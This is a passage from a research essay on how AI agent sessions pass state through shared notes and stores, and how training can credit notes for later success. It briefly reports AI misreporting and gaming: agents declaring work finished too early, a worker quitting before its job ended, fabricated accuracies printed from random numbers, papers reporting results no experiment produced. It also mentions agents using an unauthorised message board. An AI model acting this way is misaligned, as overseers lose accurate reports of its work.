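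Something similar happened when sixteen copies of Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used no coordinating agent, and the copies could communicate only through a shared repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file there, and most agents took the next most obvious problem. Failing tests drew agents to unfinished parts of the compiler much as the pellets draw termites, but a person had designed the tests with the finished compiler in mind.

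### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked whether a notebook can be part of somebody's mind. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

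Clark and Chalmers named four features of Otto's case that support this. The notebook is always at hand, he can consult it easily, he automatically trusts what he reads there, and he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. A session with a notebook can easily have the first two. Trust varies, since developers sometimes tell agents to question what earlier sessions wrote. The fourth is harder to establish because session 6 accepted the entry that session 7 reads, so the condition holds only if the two sessions count as one subject, which is the point at issue. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth feature was necessary.

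Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a close causal connection to a thinking process doesn't make an object part of that process. A mathematician's pencil doesn't do any of the thinking. Robert Rupert added in 2004 that notebooks lack typical features of human memory. For example, people remember material better if they produced it themselves, and old associations can interfere with learning new ones. Rupert preferred the simpler view that a mind makes heavy use of tools outside it. Other critics worried that Clark and Chalmers's reasoning would count too many things as part of the mind, such as every website a person habitually trusts.

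These objections count against the claim about Otto's beliefs, but they don't affect the model of linked sessions. Session 7's choices depend on *m*₇ in the same way whether the notebook is a tool or part of a mind. The same weights can behave differently with a different notebook, so a laboratory that tests them with an empty store hasn't tested the process it will run.

### What the reported projects achieved

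Since late 2025, several developers have described long projects that relied on stores they had set up deliberately. (A later section covers a message board that agents at OpenAI used without authorisation.) Besides the compiler, the browser, Mishra-Sharma's cosmology program and the Salesforce project, two research systems have detailed published records. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores a scientific dataset by running many agents that analyse data or search the literature. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports on one agent that spent ten weeks improving the design of an image-recognition network.

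| Project | Length and scale | What the store held | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Carlini) | Two weeks; nearly 2,000 sessions | Code, task claims, progress files, lists of failed approaches | Wrote the tests and redesigned them when agents got stuck |
| Browser (Lin) | One week; several hundred agents at the peak | Code, working notes, a handover report from each worker | Wrote the instructions and didn't intervene during the run |
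| Cosmology program (Mishra-Sharma) | A few days; mainly one agent | Code, a changelog used as lab notes, editable instructions | Agreed the plan with Claude and checked progress occasionally |
| Kosmos (Mitchener and colleagues) | Up to 12 hours; about 200 agent runs | A structured "world model" that combined the agents' findings | Chose the question and data, then judged the reports |
| Repeat of a published experiment (Nijkamp and colleagues) | Ten days; 47 context resets | Short state files, a journal, experiment records, a person's standing decisions | Attended once a day; received 25 escalations |
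| Image-recognition network (Safdar and Saadeldin) | Ten weeks; about 100 experiments | Code, a research log, later a synthesis of findings | Set the brief, opened each phase and sometimes changed the agent's direction |

Carlini's agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and cost just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, although it used an existing compiler for one step on one of them. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation, according to a summary on Willison's weblog. Near the end, new features and repairs often broke parts that already worked, and Carlini tried and failed to remove several remaining limitations.

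Mishra-Sharma's project involved a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Its parts depend closely on one another, so a small error early in the calculation shifts everything after it. Mishra-Sharma therefore relied mainly on one agent working in sequence. Over a few days, the agent brought the program's results within one percent of an established program's, though they didn't match acceptably in every regime. Expert groups had typically spent months or years on comparable programs with only some of the established program's features.

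The calendar length of these projects can overstate their effective horizon. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, accuracy on the first benchmark rose by about 27 percentage points, but the first accepted change accounted for about four-fifths of that gain. The eighteen experiments of the last phase, on a much larger benchmark, added only 0.26 points. The log linked the experiments over ten weeks, but a much shorter project would have achieved most of the early improvement.

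Kosmos offers better evidence that later work built on earlier work. Each cycle starts up to ten tasks, adds summaries of the results to the world model, and uses the world model to choose the next tasks. Outside scientists estimated that a run of 20 cycles produced findings that would have taken them about six months. They also judged that the equivalent research time roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled. However, they counted valuable findings as rising in proportion to the number of cycles. Neither estimate separates the benefit of shared memory from the benefit of running more analyses, which would require the comparisons in the next section.

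The Salesforce agent had to reproduce the finding that training on outdated data collapses beyond a certain delay unless the algorithm applies a correction. At each wake-up, the agent read its state files, made decisions and wrote the files back, and the software kept the session open until it had done so. Nijkamp and colleagues report that the agent kept track of its work across all 47 context resets and reproduced the finding at two model sizes. They call this one campaign an existence proof. Even if none of those resets lost anything important, the campaign is only weak evidence about fidelity. If errors are independent, a system with 94% fidelity per handover would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing all 47 without an error.

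### How the notes went wrong

Some failures occurred because one session left the next too little information. In early trials of its November 2025 harness, Anthropic found that Claude tended to attempt a whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. The next session inherited undocumented, half-finished code and spent much of its time guessing what had happened. To prevent this, Anthropic had Claude work on one feature at a time and told each session to leave code that a colleague could continue from without tidying it first.

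Saved notes can also be false. Dosu, a company that sells shared memory for coding agents, examined 107 sessions on one software project. Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, reports that agents had to learn the same build requirement in 59 of them. Dosu had saved an earlier collection of such findings, which connected failures to their fixes. But some pages gave incorrect file paths, and one made a claim its cited source didn't support.

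Kosmos links every statement in its reports to code or a publication, which makes such errors easier to trace. Independent experts checked 102 statements and found 79% accurate overall, but only 58% of those that interpreted or combined results. A typical discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. If each independently had a 79% chance of being right, all 25 would be right about 0.3% of the time. A reader can still use a report with some wrong claims, but a later agent that builds on one of them is worse off. This is a particular risk because Mitchener and colleagues found that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance.

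An accurate entry can also mislead if it omits the conditions under which it was true. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent tuned its training settings on a benchmark with ten kinds of image, then carried them over to a larger network and a benchmark with a hundred. Three of the earlier decisions were wrong there. Two techniques that had reduced accuracy now improved it, and removing a third had helped before but now did harm. The agent reconsidered these settings only after people told it to retune at the new scale. In the model's terms, the store was sufficient for the first benchmark but not for the second. *Epi* proposes that agents link each lesson to the conditions and evidence that support it, which would address this gap.

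Continuity of plan failed in other ways. Lin's team first let equal agents coordinate through a shared file, which each agent had to lock before editing. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In the final design, planning agents divided up the work, and each worker reported its findings and concerns to the planner that had requested the task. This let a plan for the whole browser guide hundreds of workers that had never seen the plan and knew nothing of the larger system.

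Writing down a plan didn't guarantee that the next session would follow it. Late in the ten-week study, the agent repeatedly noted that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of design, then proposed another small variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this caution to their own procedure, which kept a change only if it immediately improved on the best result so far. That rule discourages changes that would help only later, even if the agent has recommended them in the log. Nijkamp and colleagues report that at Salesforce, a worker ended its session before the job it was watching had finished, leaving a machine idle. A warning was added to every worker's instructions, but the failure happened again. The software was then changed to block workers from stopping early, and the problem didn't return.

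Agents most often strayed from the objective by stopping too soon. In Anthropic's trials, an agent in a later session would see that several features worked and declare the whole application finished. The team addressed this with the feature list, which gave every session the same definition of "finished" and had more than 200 entries, all initially marked as failing. According to AI Engineer, the team stored the list in a structured data format because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that form. For models that give unwarranted reasons to stop, Mishra-Sharma recommends a cruder method, in which a program restarts the agent whenever it reports completion and asks whether it is really done, up to twenty times in the example.

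## Whether research can proceed without cumulative state

If the laboratory wiped both files every hour, its forty sessions couldn't form one long process, and training couldn't reward a session for notes that paid off later. The argument that research can't afford this has four steps:

1. Research results depend on earlier results.
2. A session of fixed length can't work out all the earlier results again and still add something new.
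3. Something therefore has to persist from one session to the next.
4. AI sessions therefore have to read what earlier AI sessions wrote.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a person could carry the results across, or the laboratory could pass on only a program that had passed its tests. Steps 1 and 2 also hold much better for some tasks than for others.

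### A million steps with almost no memory

Some very long tasks need hardly any memory. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, the player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks to another peg takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle by giving each move to a separate agent.

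Each agent receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. Since each of the 20 disks is on one of three pegs, there are 3²⁰ positions, about 3.5 billion. The position and the previous move together fit in fewer than 40 bits. Earlier moves make no difference, so this store is sufficient in the sense of the previous section.

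To prevent errors, MAKER samples answers for each move until one has three more votes than any other. If a sample is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³). At a *p* of 99.9%, one sample per move would produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. With voting, the chance of even one error is about 0.1% if errors are independent. They weren't entirely independent, and one move took 18 rounds, so the system also discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, which tend to come from confused reasoning. MAKER finished the puzzle without an error, using a small, cheap model.

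This task is very different from research. The agents' instructions gave them the strategy, and every move had one right answer, so the software could count matching votes. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is creating ideas and plans, from execution, and they tested only execution. A researcher choosing the next experiment has many reasonable options and doesn't know in advance which parts of the history will matter. In preliminary work, a version whose agents also divided up the problem gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. Meyerson and colleagues write that the central question for the method is whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way. They also expect safety benefits where the method works, because an agent that sees only one small step has little scope to cause harm or collude.

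### Trees and relays

The research organisation Ought studied this question with human participants. Its *Factored Cognition Hypothesis* holds that people or machines can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly dividing them into easier, self-contained subtasks. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the larger task. For example, someone can solve an integral from a hard physics problem without knowing that physics is involved.

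Such a division forms a tree. Questions pass down the branches and answers come back up, so each worker needs only one question and perhaps a few answers to smaller ones. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes Mosaic, a web application for this kind of work. The update also considers letting the system decide how to allocate its own effort by answering questions such as which piece of work to show a particular user next. In a relay, by contrast, people work on the same task one after another, and each person inherits everything the earlier ones left.

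The forty sessions form a relay, in which each session continues the work of the one before. Dividing the work into a tree of separate questions would require much less shared state, but this suits research only partly, because experiments keep changing which questions are worth asking. Nobody could have written the question for session 7 before the network's error exploded in session 6. Whoever writes the next question has to know the answers so far, so a tree still needs cumulative state, though in fewer places.

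### The Relay Game

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay experiment using puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. A typical easy puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed it to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The first player received only the problem, and later players also received a shared document with notes and the code so far. A chain of players ended when the website accepted an answer.

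In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. A single player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each, which is within that range, but it spread this time unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five players. Four of the problems show how differently the chains went:

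| Problem | Contributions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved quickly, each player building on the last |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Unsolved, though the answer was only 0.00000001 out |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, with a one-line bug still in the code |

The 41 players on the last problem had almost seven hours between them. One line of their program wrongly marked a number's first digit as absent. By then the program was large, and nobody managed to understand it and find the faulty line in ten minutes.

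Ought treated the experiment as exploratory. The players had little practice at working this way, a small group did much of the work and was spread across too many problems, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such puzzles than one person working alone. The project's leader later added that the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software might each explain the poor results.

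These players had cumulative state and still did badly, so they must have lacked something else, and one thing they lacked was time. A session of *L* minutes with *r* minutes of catching up leaves *L* − *r* minutes for new work. With ten-minute turns and eight minutes of reading, an hour of new work takes 30 turns, or five hours. In one-hour sessions, the same eight minutes would hardly matter. One player reported opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so the forty sessions would lose less time to reading, although long notes would still take up context.

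The players also lacked tests that could locate a mistake. Project Euler's website shows only whether the final answer is right, whereas the agents that wrote the C compiler had tests that exposed failures in particular features. Many players also had no good next step. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, as in a tree-structured division of work. One such job was writing a fast check for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the full problem.

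### Ideas that take longer than a session to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a harder version of the time problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had proposed building a capable system out of many copies of a weaker agent, each of which works only briefly. Yudkowsky imagined clever agents that live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. He saw no way for a series of them to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. In that case, the agents' good intentions would give no assurance about what the program did.

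Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the dispute was about how far cognitive work can be divided, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

Models now start each session with calculus already in their weights, so the objection applies only to subjects that are new to them. Such a subject would also have to take longer than a session to *learn* from good notes, which is a much stronger condition than taking longer than a session to discover. A model can read in a minute what took an hour to find out in an earlier session. A project might still build up more new theory than a model can learn in one session. The laboratory could then use some sessions to make the theory easier to learn, or train the model on it,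 which would move the cumulative state into the weights.

### Research with and without earlier work

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) ran an experiment similar to doing the forty-session project with and without its store. A team of agents wrote 40 papers in sequence, spending about an hour and a quarter on each. Every paper aimed to improve a small model's accuracy on the same 500 mathematics problems by finding better ways to prompt it. Before each paper, the agents read five of their own earlier papers and five from the scientific literature.

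Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2% when the agents could read their own earlier papers. When they couldn't, it levelled off between 73.4% and 73.8%, with little improvement after about the tenth paper. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on access to earlier work. Without it, the project was in effect a series of independent attempts with only the best one counted, and further attempts bring diminishing gains. Three more runs with access averaged 77.4%, which makes luck a less likely explanation. When three teams worked in parallel and shared their papers, they reached 76.2% after seven papers instead of 23 and eventually reached 79.8%, at three times the cost.

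This is evidence for step 1, but the research was modest. Each experiment was cheap and produced a score immediately, and Schmidgall and Moor judged that the better discoveries were mainly variations on known methods.

Larger engineering tasks show a similar dependence on saved state. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AiScientist, in which specialised agents share a workspace of plans, code, experiment logs and failure diagnoses. They tested it on replicating published machine-learning papers from scratch and on 22 past machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each task. Removing the durable workspace lowered the average replication score from 33.7 to 27.3 and the share of competitions in which the system earned a medal from 82% to 50%. The system still produced valid entries about as often, so the loss came in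 later rounds of improvement. The comparison may exaggerate the value of memory, because the rest of the system was designed around the workspace. Even without the workspace, the system scored 4.7 points higher on replication than a simpler agent, so the way the agents divided the work also mattered.

In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed one part of an agent's memory at a time. Their agents made 100 attempts at each of ten machine-learning competitions and 50 attempts at each of 50 programming tasks to speed up calculations on a graphics processor. In the basic version, an agent could modify the best solution so far and see the most recent attempts that fitted in its context, about six on average. It also kept a library of lessons. Adding a short digest of every attempt, with the option of opening the full record, improved scores by an average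 of 8.6%. Replacing older attempts with one running summary improved them by only 0.3%.

The digests made no difference in the first tenth of a run, when there was little to remember. After that, 12.0% of attempts with digests set a new best score, compared with 10.2% in the basic version. These gains are much smaller than AiScientist's, probably because the basic version already kept the two things that mattered most, the current best program and the latest results. Most progress also came early, with speed on the programming tasks rising by 65% in the first half of the attempts and by a further 7% in the second.

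How much an attempt depends on earlier ones also varies with the task. Tam and colleagues compared their best design with two systems that explore several lines of solutions and give the model a narrower view of past attempts. In the competitions, where success often depends on choosing the right type of model, both systems had nearly caught up after 100 attempts. On the programming tasks, where one improvement builds on another, they fell further behind.

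A high score alone doesn't show how much memory contributed compared with the rest of the system. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), for example, reports medals in 56% of a broader set of competitions and credits the structured accumulation of experience. A fairer test would give linked sessions and independent restarts the same computing time. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published results in real research repositories, lists as future work both separating run length from the number of restarts and removing memory components one at a time.

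### What the store has to contain

Cumulative state consists of several kinds of content, and a project can do without some of them more easily than others.

A result takes up little space, and a later session may need only the fact that a certain rule cut training time by 4%. But a bare result is often too little to build on. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements. Missing settings, such as learning rates, made up about a quarter of the gaps.

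Code supplies many of those details, so it is the hardest content to drop. For papers about algorithms, however, Liu and colleagues propose keeping only the core modules, often a tenth or a hundredth of the full repository, and letting an agent rewrite the routine parts when it needs them. Better models could regenerate more of a repository within one session, which would weaken step 2.

A project can continue without a record of its failures, but it loses time when sessions repeat them. If ten later sessions each spent their hour repeating session 6's failed experiment, the project would lose a quarter of its time. Liu and colleagues reported that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the total cost of 24,008 recorded agent runs on a set of AI research tasks. Notes would have saved only part of that cost, because they can't prevent every failure.

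Records of failures also help later sessions judge successes. As *XScientist* (2026) points out, an agent that sees only the final successful experiment can't tell whether someone changed the measure of success midway or dropped a failed comparison without reporting it. People seldom write up these details because it takes so much effort. *Symposium* (2026) calls them the "lore of the laboratory" and argues that agents can now record them with little effort.

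Plans are easier to replace. MAKER's agents were given theirs in the instructions, and a person who reads the latest results can write a new one. A capable session could also make its own plan from the code and results, although it might abandon work that needed several more hours to show a benefit. For example, session 15's reorganisation of the code would be of little use if session 20 had no record of which experiments it was meant to speed up.

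Tacit understanding is what researchers know but haven't written down, such as a sense of which results to distrust. In a human laboratory, people remember it and pass it on as they work together. The forty sessions share the same weights and therefore the same general skills, which the players in the Relay Game could not rely on. But each session has to get any feel for this particular project from the files.

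### The cost of carrying state

Keeping everything isn't the best policy either. In *Controllable Memory Usage*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe *memory anchoring*, in which a model keeps relying on old material when it should be thinking afresh. They generated long histories of imaginary research and tutoring projects, then gave four models summaries of them along with a new request. Another model scored how heavily each answer relied on the history, from 1 to 5. Scores clustered at 4 and 5 even when the models were told to rely on the history as little as possible. The histories were synthetic, and heavy reliance is often what a user wants. Still, telling session 30 to ignore the notebook may work less well than withholding it. Huang and colleagues were also able to train models to follow the requested level of reliance more closely.

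Records of failure can narrow the search in the same way. On five open-ended research tasks, Liu and colleagues found that such records sped up progress but could also confine a capable agent to the range of ideas the earlier run had tried.

Deleting old lessons can help. In experiments by Tam and colleagues, having a library of lessons improved scores by 2.1%, and removing any lesson that the agent hadn't used for five attempts added another 4.1% on average. With one of the models, this cut the library from 312 lessons to 31 by the end of a competition. Turning proven lessons into permanent rules helped less, partly because a rule could stay in force after the solution had changed and the rule no longer applied.

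Some inherited errors are worse than outdated advice. Some of the papers that agents wrote for Schmidgall and Moor reported results that didn't match any experiment. When code failed, the repair software sometimes deleted the core of a method, or wrote a program that printed plausible accuracies based on random numbers. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before they reported an accuracy, but each paper became available to other agents as soon as it was uploaded, without this check.

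### Who has to write it

The remaining step, step 4, is the claim that AI sessions must read what earlier AI sessions wrote. This is false for a small project, because a person can carry the state between sessions. If that person spends fifteen minutes after each session reading the results and writing instructions for the next one, forty sessions would take ten hours. At that rate, the C compiler project, which had nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, would need about 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. People under that pressure would probably start pasting the agent's own summary into the instructions, so later sessions would be reading AI-written text.

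Software can also carry state. MAKER's agents had to report the new position after each move, but an ordinary program could have calculated it. In the forty-session project, a program could keep the fastest algorithm that passed the test, record its measured training time and delete everything else. Experiments by Tam and colleagues give a rough idea of how much performance agents lose without a full record of earlier work. On tasks where software could score each attempt, agents that had no lessons and saw only the last few attempts did roughly a tenth worse than agents with a digest of every attempt. The loss could be much larger where no such test exists, such as when it is still undecided what a project should measure.

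Even then, an AI session wrote the surviving algorithm. A test measures how fast the algorithm trains a network, but reveals little about its comments, variable names or any code the test never runs. So a weaker form of step 4 usually holds, in which later sessions read some AI-written material but don't need free-form notes. A later section considers passing on only checked work as a safety measure.

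Developers are mostly moving toward keeping more detailed shared records. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) observes that agents now write research records as well as read them, and proposes a language that makes the relationships between findings explicit enough for software to check. The format that Liu and colleagues designed also preserves failed experiments, abandoned approaches and the reasons for decisions. Projects that adopt such records may well do better research, but they will also rely on AI-written text more than the experiments so far have shown to be necessary.

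## How training rewards a note for later success

Suppose session 15 of the forty-session project spends five minutes on a note for session 16. This lowers session 15's score by *c* points and raises session 16's by *b* points. Training on hourly scores would gradually eliminate such notes however large *b* is, as in the note-taking version of the prisoner's dilemma, where *c* was 1/2 and *b* was 1. If every session gets the project's total score instead, the note changes that score by *b* − *c*, so training encourages it if *b* is greater than *c*.

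With a discount factor γ per session, the condition becomes γ*b* > *c*. A note that loses 3 points now and gains 5 in the next session meets it if γ is above 0.6. Many notes help more than one session, though, and small benefits add up. If a note loses 3 points and adds half a point to each of the 25 sessions after session 15, it gains 12.5 points without discounting and still about 4.2 with a γ of 0.9.

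The laboratory wants every note for which *b* exceeds *c*, because each one improves the project by the difference. Under hourly scores, detailed instructions could make up for some of the missing notes. Cursor tried such instructions with its coding model Composer, which summarises its own context when the window fills. Cassano and Rush report in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the best instructions ran to thousands of tokens, with nearly a dozen sections on what to keep, and produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. Cursor then trained Composer with a reward for the whole task, which also covered the summaries. After that, a prompt of little more than "Please summarize the conversation" produced summaries of about 1,000 tokens and halved the error that summarising caused.

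The laboratory could also have a grader score each note at the end of the hour. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System*, argue against this kind of reward. What is worth remembering depends on the context, so reliable grading needs costly annotation, and a poor criterion can teach a model to satisfy the grader without doing the task better. Later success is a more attractive measure because the notes are meant to improve it and the laboratory already measures it.

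### Comparing attempts at the same task

Much of this training builds on *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy gradient method that judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task. In the form that Mao and colleagues write out, it works as follows:

1. The model makes *n* attempts at one task, and attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ.
2. The algorithm computes an *advantage* for each attempt, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε), where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
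3. Every token in attempt *i* receives the advantage *A*ᵢ. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. A limit keeps each update small. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The algorithm maximises the smaller of ρ*A* and clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)*A*, where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With δ = 0.2, it gains nothing by making a good token more than 20% likelier before the model makes new attempts.

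If four attempts earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their mean is 0.6. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Developers vary this calculation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without the division, because dividing magnifies trivial differences when all the attempts are equally correct.

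The comparison is fair only if the attempts start from the same position. Suppose the laboratory runs two copies of its project. In the first, session 7 starts with a good notebook, from which a typical session would score 80, but it works badly and scores 75. In the second, session 7 starts with a poor notebook, from which a typical session would score 50, but it works well and scores 60. GRPO compares 75 with 60, so it reinforces the bad work in the first copy and discourages the good work in the second.

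Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, describe the resulting credit as noisy or biased. Noise is probably the larger problem. Inherited luck cancels out over enough groups, as it did for policy gradient methods in the game against one's past self, but that may take a great many groups. A single score at the end also doesn't show whether a failure came from the session's own edit, something false that it inherited, or a later session that overwrote a useful entry.

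### Scoring a memory after 32 sessions

Yan and colleagues trained a model to keep notes on long conversations between two people. Each conversation has many sessions, which the software cuts into chunks. For each chunk, the model first lists the facts worth keeping, *z*. Then, with a different prompt, it chooses an operation *a*, which may insert, update or delete an entry. The memory *M* after chunk *k* of session *t* is

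*M*ₜ,ₖ = T(*M*ₜ,ₖ₋₁, *z*ₜ,ₖ, *a*ₜ,ₖ)

where T simply carries out the operation. This is the update rule U from the earlier model of linked sessions, applied several times per session. To produce a reward, a separate model with fixed weights answers questions from the memory. The reward is the overlap in words between its answers and the correct ones, known as the F1 score, with a deduction if the memory grows too large.

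The training has a global and a local branch. In the global branch, the model works through the whole conversation 16 times. The reward for session *t* depends on how well the *final* memory supports answers to questions whose evidence appeared in session *t*. In a conversation of 32 sessions, a fact noted in session 1 earns credit only if it is still in memory after session 32. GRPO then compares the 16 runs session by session, although their memories have diverged by then. Credit is also assigned by where the evidence appeared, so if the model deletes a session 3 fact during session 20, session 3 receives most of the penalty.

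The local branch makes the comparison fairer. The software saves the memory before each session, selects about half of the sessions at random, and reruns each one alone four times from the same saved memory. It scores the memory as soon as each rerun ends. Any difference between the four scores must come from what the model did in that session or from chance in the answering. On its own, this branch would not reward anything beyond a single session.

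Yan and colleagues also lengthened the conversations gradually, from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32, and started each stage from the best version of the previous one. They trained on only two conversations, with 328 questions, and tested on seven others. With a model of 7 billion weights in every role, F1 was 50.6, compared with 43.1 for Memory-R1, an earlier method trained on final results alone. The tests of individual components used a larger model to answer the questions:

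| Version | F1 | Needed evidence missing from the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 6.7% |
| Plain GRPO, without the local branch | 46.6 | 10.2% |
| Trained on 32 sessions from the start | 24.1 | 46.5% |

The gradual lengthening mattered far more than the fairer comparison. When training began at 32 sessions, F1 on the validation conversation rose to 47 and then fell to 27, because early mistakes spread through everything that followed. The difficulty of learning from distant results naturally hinders long incentivized episodes, but a three-stage schedule was enough to overcome it here.

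These results provide little evidence about sacrifice. The model has no other work to do during a session, so it gives up almost nothing by writing a note, apart from the size penalty. In the terms of the worked case, *c* is close to zero.

### When keeping one fact means dropping another

Notes have a clearer drawback when space is limited. In *Learning What to Remember*, Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) trained a model to read scientific papers in chunks of 1,024 tokens and rewrite a memory of at most 256 tokens after each chunk. A second model, with fixed weights, used the memory to identify the methods, tasks, datasets and measures in each chunk and the relations between them. In that memory, a detail that will help with chunk 9 may displace one that would help with chunk 3.

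Their method, Memory Gain Policy Optimization (MGPO), asks how much each rewrite adds to what the memory already offered. Let *F*(*t*, *j*) be the second model's score on chunk *j* when it uses the memory from after rewrite *t*. In a paper of *N* chunks, the gain from rewrite *t* is

MGₜ = Σ [*F*(*t*, *j*) − *F*(*t* − 1, *j*)], summed over *j* = *t*, …, *N*

If a rewrite lowers the score on the current chunk by 0.3 and raises it on each of the next four by 0.1, its gain is 0.1. Training credits each rewrite with its own gain plus those of all later rewrites. Most terms cancel in that sum, which leaves

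*G*ₜ = Σ *F*(*j*, *j*) − Σ *F*(*t* − 1, *j*)

again with both sums from *j* = *t* to *N*. The left-hand sum is the ordinary total of present and later scores. The sum subtracted from it depends only on the memory before the rewrite, so nothing the model does at step *t* can change it. On average, MGPO therefore pushes the model in the same direction as plain reward for later scores would. It makes that push less noisy, and in a test with an untrained writer it reduced the variance of the updates by about 25%, although the uncertainty range ran from 6% to 43%.

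Without any memory, the second model scored an F1 of 40.0 for entities and 18.0 for relations. With notes from an untrained writer, it scored 37.8 and 15.5. After MGPO, the scores rose to 51.3 and 26.5, and the average memory shrank from 202 tokens to 43. Tang and colleagues also tried three simpler rewards: the final score for the document, the total of later scores without the subtraction, and each rewrite's gain on the current chunk alone. None of the three consistently beat having no memory on both tasks. Designers therefore have a practical reason to reward notes for more than their immediate gain, but totaling later scores didn't work reliably either, which shows that a longer span doesn't help much if the credit is too noisy.

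The trained writer also kept some rewrites that hurt performance on the current chunk but helped on later ones. This is the same trade as in the worked case, and the writer learned it from reward, but the loss and the gain both occur within one document.

Applying this method to research would take a lot of computing time. Scoring every saved memory on every later chunk of a 40-chunk document takes 860 runs of the second model, including those with an empty memory, compared with 40 runs to simply read the document. If each chunk were an hour-long research session, that would be 860 hours instead of 40. The method also requires later tasks to stay the same whatever the notebook contains, and in research they usually don't.

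### Credit that changes the store and leaves the model alone

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) passes credit back over a series of separate tasks without training the model. For each new task, an agent retrieves a few memories of past tasks, attempts the task, and saves a new memory of how it went. The software records which memories the agent retrieved and treats them as the parents of the new one. These links form a family tree of memories, which the paper calls a provenance graph.

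Each memory *m* carries a value *Q*(*m*), which helps decide whether the agent will retrieve it again. When a task earns reward *R* and produces a new memory, the error in the value of each retrieved memory is

*R* + γ*Q*(new memory) − *Q*(*m*)

The software adjusts the retrieved memories by a fraction of this error. It then passes the error back to their parents, grandparents and so on, multiplying it by γλ at each link; λ sets how fast credit fades. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a parent gets 45% of the adjustment, a grandparent about 20% and a great-grandparent about 9%. A memory can therefore gain value from a task in which the agent never read it, if the agent used one of its descendants.

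On five benchmarks of coding, tool use and similar work, agents solved an average of 56.2% of new tasks with MemQ, 53.7% with the best competing method and 48.5% without memory. When Liao and colleagues stopped the error from reaching earlier ancestors, success on new tasks fell by 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points on the three benchmarks they tested. On multiple-choice questions, where past procedures are of little use, MemQ led the best alternative by less than one point.

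The model's weights never change, so this process can't train the model to sacrifice anything for later tasks. It does change how the agent behaves, because the agent retrieves memories more often when they lead to later successes. If a developer later trained the model on its successful runs, the weights would come to reflect some of this selection.

### Notes that use up working time

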